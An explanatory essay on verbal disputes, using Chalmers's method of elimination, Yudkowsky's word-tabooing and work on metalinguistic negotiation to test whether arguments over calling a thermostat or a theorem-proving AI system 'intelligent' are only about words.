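James told them the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time. This satisfied most of the campers. One or two called it a "shuffling evasion" and said they meant plain honest English "round".

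James's general advice was to ask what practical difference it would make if one side were right, and to call a dispute idle if nobody could find any. But a dispute that looks idle may not be only about words, because the right experiment may not have been found yet. James borrowed an example from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who thought his colleagues had wasted their time arguing about certain compounds. Some said that each compound was an unstable mixture of two substances, others that it had a hydrogen atom moving about inside it, and Ostwald was sure that no experiment could favour either view. In 1911, however, Ludwig Knorr separated one such compound into two forms, so the chemists had been arguing about a real difference.

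### Chalmers's method

A century later, Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) gave a more exact account. A dispute over a sentence is *verbal* if the two sides disagree about the sentence only because they disagree about what some word in it means. It is *partly verbal* if they also disagree about something else that affects whether the sentence is true. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on who is having it. Two campers who agree about where everyone moved are having a verbal dispute over "The man went round the squirrel". If one of them thinks the animal was a mouse, they may be having a real dispute over the same sentence.

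People often can't say what they mean by a word, so comparing definitions may not get them far. Chalmers recommends a *method of elimination* that doesn't need definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with any synonyms that both sides accept.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, where the disagreement is not itself verbal and is part of the original dispute.
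3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it was, with one exception.

The *residue* is whatever the two sides still disagree about after the ban. Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether Smith is a murderer. Without the word "murderer", they still disagree about whether he poisoned the soup. They may also disagree about whether he is a good gardener, but that isn't part of the dispute. Chalmers's rough check for whether a leftover disagreement is part of the dispute is to imagine it resolved each way. If the neighbours agreed on whether Smith poisoned the soup, they would also agree on whether he is a murderer, whichever answer they reached. Agreeing on whether he is a good gardener wouldn't settle the dispute.

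Two people who know the size and orbit of Pluto may disagree about whether it is a planet, and also about whether astronomers should use words in whatever way is most useful for science. Settling the second question might settle the first, but only by settling how to use the word "planet", so Chalmers doesn't count the second disagreement as evidence that the first is about more than the word.

When people argue about what something is, they can use subscripts to separate the meanings of the word. In the debate over free will, one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Chalmers would have them drop "freedom" and call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. They may then find a clearer disagreement, about whether people need freedom₂ to be morally responsible. Or they may find that they agree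 about everything each kind of freedom is good for, which would mean they were arguing only about the word.

The exception is words that are too basic to replace. If two people disagree about whether mice are conscious, they can ban "conscious" and say that mice "have experiences", or that there is "something it is like" to be a mouse, but these phrases only repeat the claim. They might agree on everything else about mice and still disagree on this. Chalmers doesn't conclude that the dispute is verbal, because the speakers have no more basic words in which to state it. He calls a concept like this a *bedrock* concept, and thinks the moral "ought" is probably another. Most words can be replaced. If two people agreed on every other fact about a vehicle and still argued about whether it was a car, few people would think the question was deep.

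Yudkowsky arrived at the same technique independently in *Taboo Your Words*. He named it after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it or the words most obviously associated with it. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says that the tree makes the air vibrate and Barry says that nobody hears anything, and each can accept the other's claim. Yudkowsky's rule is stricter than Chalmers's because it also forbids replacing the banned word with another single label. He tells people to describe what an observer would see and how the thing works inside.

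### Nora and Viktor without the word

Nora and Viktor can now try this on their thermostat, without using the words "intelligent", "smart" or "clever". Nora says it keeps the room between 19 and 20 degrees on mild nights and most cold ones by responding to the temperature. Viktor agrees. He says it consists of a strip of metal and a contact, will be no better at its job in ten years and has no concept of a room, and that somebody else chose the temperature. Nora agrees with all of that.

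Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is intelligent can look for a prediction they also disagree about. Both expect a lamp under the thermostat to leave the house cold by warming its sensor. Both would buy the thermostat for a small flat but wouldn't put it in charge of a hospital's heating. Neither thinks that anyone could hurt it.

If intelligence₁ is getting good results by responding to circumstances, and intelligence₂ is understanding one's situation, Nora and Viktor both say that the thermostat has the first and lacks the second. Viktor may still object that intelligence₂ is what intelligence *really* is. Chalmers anticipates this objection and doesn't see what difference it would make once the two sides agree about everything else that is true of each property. He thinks that placing great value on having the right belief about which property deserves the name would be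 a kind of fetish.

So this dispute was wholly verbal, but that result holds only for Nora and Viktor as described here. If Viktor thought people should admire only things that understand, and Nora admired the thermostat, they would still disagree about admiration.

### McCarthy and Searle without the word

McCarthy and Searle disagreed about the word "belief", so banning "intelligent" would not test whether their dispute is only about a word. McCarthy credited a thermostat with three beliefs, and Searle insisted that it had none. The test requires them to give up "belief", "think" and "know".

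Chalmers suggests that instead of asking "What is a belief?", people should list the roles they want beliefs to play and find out which states can play which roles. Little then depends on which of those states is really belief. Two of the roles are relevant here. Let belief₁ be a state that people find useful to ascribe because it helps them explain a system's behavior as an attempt to reach its goals. Let belief₂ be a state that means something to the system that has it, whether or not anybody finds it useful to ascribe.

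The thermostat has belief₁. Searle can accept this, since he knew that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open and had an explanation for it. He denied that the thermostat has belief₂, and McCarthy's case for the thermostat doesn't require it to have belief₂. So far, Searle and McCarthy look much like Nora and Viktor.

Searle and McCarthy disagree when they turn from thermostats to people. Searle held that people's beliefs have a meaning that no program could supply. McCarthy compared the thermostat's beliefs to the number one, which suggests that people have many more beliefs than a thermostat but not a different kind. They therefore have reason to disagree about this sentence, which contains none of the banned words: "A person's inner state is about the room because of something more than the part it plays in explaining what the person does."

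This remaining disagreement passes Chalmers's check fairly well. If both men accepted the sentence, McCarthy would have much less reason to put a thermostat and a person on one scale, and if both rejected it, Searle would lose his main reason for saying that they differ in kind. Either might still keep his own use of "belief", so the original dispute was partly verbal. But the remaining disagreement affects what each should expect of machines. Someone who agrees with Searle thinks that better programming alone will never produce understanding, while someone who agrees with McCarthy can expect it to develop by degrees.

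If Nora says that a thermostat believes the room is cold and Viktor says that it believes nothing, but both regard talk of its beliefs as a handy shorthand, their dispute is only about the word "believes". McCarthy and Searle could say the same two sentences about the same thermostat and disagree about more than the word.

### A machine that helped to prove a theorem

In November 2026 an AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Leila might say that the system is intelligent and Owen that it isn't, even though both accept the proof and neither suspects that a person secretly did the system's share of the work.

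When Owen and Leila stop using the word "intelligent", they find far more to disagree about than Nora and Viktor did. Owen says the system has absorbed nearly everything mathematicians have written and would fail in a subject with no literature. Leila expects it to manage. He says it will learn nothing from this conjecture that helps it with the next one, and she thinks it will learn something. He also says the symbols in the proof mean nothing to the system, and that it has no experience and so can't be pleased with the proof. Leila thinks the symbols probably do mean something to it. She suspects it has some sort of experience, though she isn't confident.

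An experiment could answer the first question. Suppose a mathematician invents a new algebraic structure, writes down its rules and sets twenty unpublished problems about it. Owen predicts that the system will solve at most three, and Leila predicts at least twelve. If it solves fifteen, Owen is wrong about this part of the dispute, whatever "intelligent" means. If it solves eight, both predictions are wrong.

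To find out whether the system learns anything lasting, the mathematician could give it forty related problems, correct its answers and wait a week. She could then give forty more to both this system and a fresh copy that never saw the first batch. If the two do equally well, the practice had no lasting effect. If the system does better only when it can read its notes from the first session, Leila and Owen may disagree about whether to call that learning, but that would be a new and minor dispute about a word.

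The word "understanding" needs to be split into separate meanings. Teachers test whether a student understands a proof by asking which step would fail without a certain assumption, or by inserting a mistake to see whether the student notices. The same tests work on a machine. But Owen could watch the system pass them all and say he had meant a different question, whether the symbols mean anything to it, which McCarthy and Searle left unresolved.

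| Sentence in the residue | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| It can solve problems in a subject that nobody has written about | New problems, with predictions made beforehand |
| It still benefits a week later from what it practised | A comparison with a fresh copy |
| It can find the step that fails without a given assumption | Asking it |
| The symbols mean something to it | No agreed test |
| It has experiences | No agreed test |

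The last sentence in the table may be bedrock. Chalmers thinks people could know everything about a system's behaviour and organisation and still have a real question about whether it is conscious. He reports that Dennett regards any further question as empty once people know what a system can discriminate, report and so on. Yudkowsky's rule is closer to Dennett's view. In his example, Yudkowsky is willing to replace "auditory experience" with a description of how the brain processes sound, and Chalmers would object that this leaves out the experience. So the two versions of the method can give different results for the same dispute. Chalmers admits he has no foolproof way to tell which concepts are bedrock.

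Owen also has to say which of these sentences his verdict depends on. If he would call the system intelligent once it had solved the twenty problems, the experiment is relevant to his dispute with Leila. If he would still refuse because it has no experiences, the experiment is worth doing but won't change his mind. Arguments about AI can go on for a long time when one person keeps citing test results and the other is asking about consciousness.

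The method can also reveal disagreements between people who seem to agree. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say that artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using words like "computers" or "think", they might find that they expected very different things. Likewise, two managers who both call the theorem-proving system intelligent may disagree about whether to let it run a laboratory unsupervised.

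### When ordinary usage favours one side

The campers who wanted plain honest English had a reasonable complaint, because words have public meanings and a speaker can get them wrong. Chalmers imagines a *deferential squirrel case*, in which both sides mean by "go round" whatever English speakers in general mean by it, and English speakers mean just one thing. One side is then right. The dispute also doesn't fit the usual definition of a verbal dispute, on which each side means something different by the sentence, because one side asserts the same thing the other denies.

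The same might be true of "intelligent". If Nora had meant to follow ordinary usage, and a thorough study of English showed that nothing counts as intelligent unless it understands its situation, then she would have been wrong about the thermostat and Viktor would have been right.

Chalmers accepts this and still regards the dispute as verbal. Nora would have learned a fact about English and nothing about thermostats. He gives the example of a prize offered on condition that the man goes round the squirrel. The answer then matters, but people can find it by studying how English speakers talk. A dispute about the exact position of a particle normally matters as little as the squirrel dispute does without the prize. But if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on that position, studying English would not help settle the dispute.

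Someone who believes intelligence has a hidden nature can press the complaint further by pointing out that two prospectors who disagree about whether a lump of pyrite is gold are not arguing about a word. But the prospectors can state their disagreement without the word "gold", since one thinks the lump has the same make-up as a coin in his pocket and the other doesn't. Viktor can similarly say that a single mechanism explains why people and octopuses can solve problems, and that the thermostat lacks it. Nora may doubt that any such mechanism exists, and that is a real disagreement that scientists can investigate. It is part of the dispute about the thermostat only if discovering the mechanism would change her verdict. It probably wouldn't, because she has always known that the thermostat is just a strip and a contact.

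### Arguing about how to use the word

People who agree on the facts may still care a great deal about which word is used. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) describes two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who taste the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, but cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone in the kitchen calls a dish spicy, so each is pressing for the use of the word that would lead to the chili they want. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which speakers bargain over how to use a word while seeming to talk only about the thing it describes. They think it is common, as when colleagues argue about whether a shared office is "cold". Both colleagues can see that the thermometer reads 19 degrees, and they are deciding whether to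 turn up the thermostat.

Plunkett and Sundell imagine two people arguing about whether waterboarding is torture. One uses the United Nations definition, which covers any act that inflicts severe suffering to get information or to punish. The other uses a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain as intense as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to the body. They could agree on exactly what interrogators do to a prisoner, and each could be right in his own sense of the word. But the sense a government adopts will still affect what happens to the prisoner.

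By Chalmers's method, the disagreement about how to use "torture" doesn't count as a residue, because it bears on the original sentence only through the word. Plunkett and Sundell call such disagreements genuine. Chalmers also regards questions about what words ought to mean as substantive, and he uses the torture example himself to show that a verbal dispute need not be *merely* verbal. The two accounts differ mostly in what they call "verbal", which Chalmers doesn't think is worth arguing about.

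Leila and Owen may be negotiating in this way. Perhaps Owen is a mathematician who doesn't want software to share the credit with people who devoted their careers to the problem. Perhaps Leila fears that people who think AI isn't intelligent will be careless with it. If a law or contract attached duties to "intelligent" systems, a company that sold them would also have a reason to prefer a narrow meaning. Listing only facts about the machine would not reveal these motives.

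It therefore helps to ask each of them what they expect to happen if their use of the word wins, again without using the word. Leila might say that nobody should leave the system unsupervised. Owen might agree immediately, but if he says that supervision is a waste of money, they have found a disagreement worth having. Plunkett and Sundell would point out that the practical question is the motive for the argument, not its topic. A couple who argue about whether Subarus are good cars are arguing about Subarus, even if they only started because they need to buy a car. That distinction is fair, but it is usually quicker to discuss which car to buy. Winning the argument over the word also guarantees very little, since a journal could call the system intelligent and still refuse to list it as an author.

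Marques's *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* argues that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. Simple cases support both claims. Two people can agree that waterboarding is torture and disagree about whether it is ever permissible, and two editors can argue over whether "email" needs a hyphen when nothing of value depends on it. So some people who argue about "intelligent", perhaps including Nora and Viktor, may have no hidden stake in the word.

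### Who controls what a word means

In *Chalmers’s Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, the philosopher Herman Cappelen grants that banning a word can help, but objects that Chalmers assumes people control what their words mean. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Fixing Language* quotes his view that the deliberate improvement of concepts is "a process we have little or no control over".

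In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, Cappelen argues that what a word refers to depends partly on how people introduced it and passed it on, and nobody can change that history or even discover most of it. It also depends on how people have used the word since, which for an English word means billions of remarks over a very long time. Even someone who knew all these facts wouldn't know how they combine to determine a meaning. If he is right, Nora and Viktor can't make "intelligent" mean success at tasks just by agreeing to.

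But the method of elimination only requires the disputants to stop using the word temporarily, which takes much less control than changing its meaning. Subscripts require slightly more, since one person has to introduce "intelligence₁" and the other has to accept it. *Conceptual Engineering, Metasemantic Externalism and Speaker-Meaning* argues that this is often easy. On that view, people who revise concepts are mostly changing what speakers mean by a word on particular occasions, and can leave its meaning in the language alone. Riggs adds that if outside factors like past usage do fix what words mean, then people who want better concepts weren't trying to change meaning in that sense anyway.

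Cappelen's objection is stronger when concept-splitting is proposed as a public reform, because two people can agree to say "learns" and "has goals" instead of "intelligent", but they can't make newspapers do the same.

He also argues that people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word. In his example, two speakers use "family" for slightly different groups of people. They are still both talking about families, and their disagreement can have enormous effects on how people live. By the same reasoning, Nora and Viktor are both talking about intelligence and do disagree about it. One can accept this and still ask what their disagreement affects. People can list the effects of a disagreement about families without using the word "family", such as who may adopt a child or visit a patient in hospital. Leila and Owen could draw up a similar list for the AI system. Nora and Viktor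 tried to do the same for the thermostat but found nothing to list.

### When the dispute moves to the next word

Banning "intelligent" may just make people argue about "understands", and banning that may make them argue about "means". Chalmers expects this and recommends repeating the procedure until the speakers reach words they use in the same way. The replacements are often less disputed than the original. Nora and Viktor had no trouble with "keeps the room between 19 and 20 degrees". Owen and Leila got stuck on "means something to it", but by then they had separated several questions they could answer from the ones they couldn't.

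The procedure may have no natural place to stop. Chalmers considers an opponent who thinks that no word is more basic than the rest, so people can always explain one in terms of another. He has no conclusive argument against this view, but he thinks it is less plausible because disputes about consciousness and morality keep returning to the same few concepts. Even if the opponent is right, each round of the method can make a dispute clearer.

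Failing to find a residue also doesn't prove that there is none. People may be bad at putting their disagreement into words, or may give up too early, as Ostwald did with his compounds. The failure is better evidence that no residue exists when the dispute is about a thermostat than when it is about an AI system, because two engineers can list nearly everything there is to know about a metal strip.

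Finally, someone who holds the one-property view could claim that "intelligent" is a bedrock word, meaning that no simpler words can express it. Viktor then couldn't restate his point without the word, and his failure to do so wouldn't show that the dispute is only verbal. Chalmers replies to similar claims that speakers can usually explain what is at issue in other terms. People trying to explain "conscious" mostly produce synonyms, but they explain "intelligent" by talking about solving problems, learning, understanding and having goals. Viktor did this at the start, before anyone had asked him to avoid the word, when he said that the thermostat doesn't understand what a room is.
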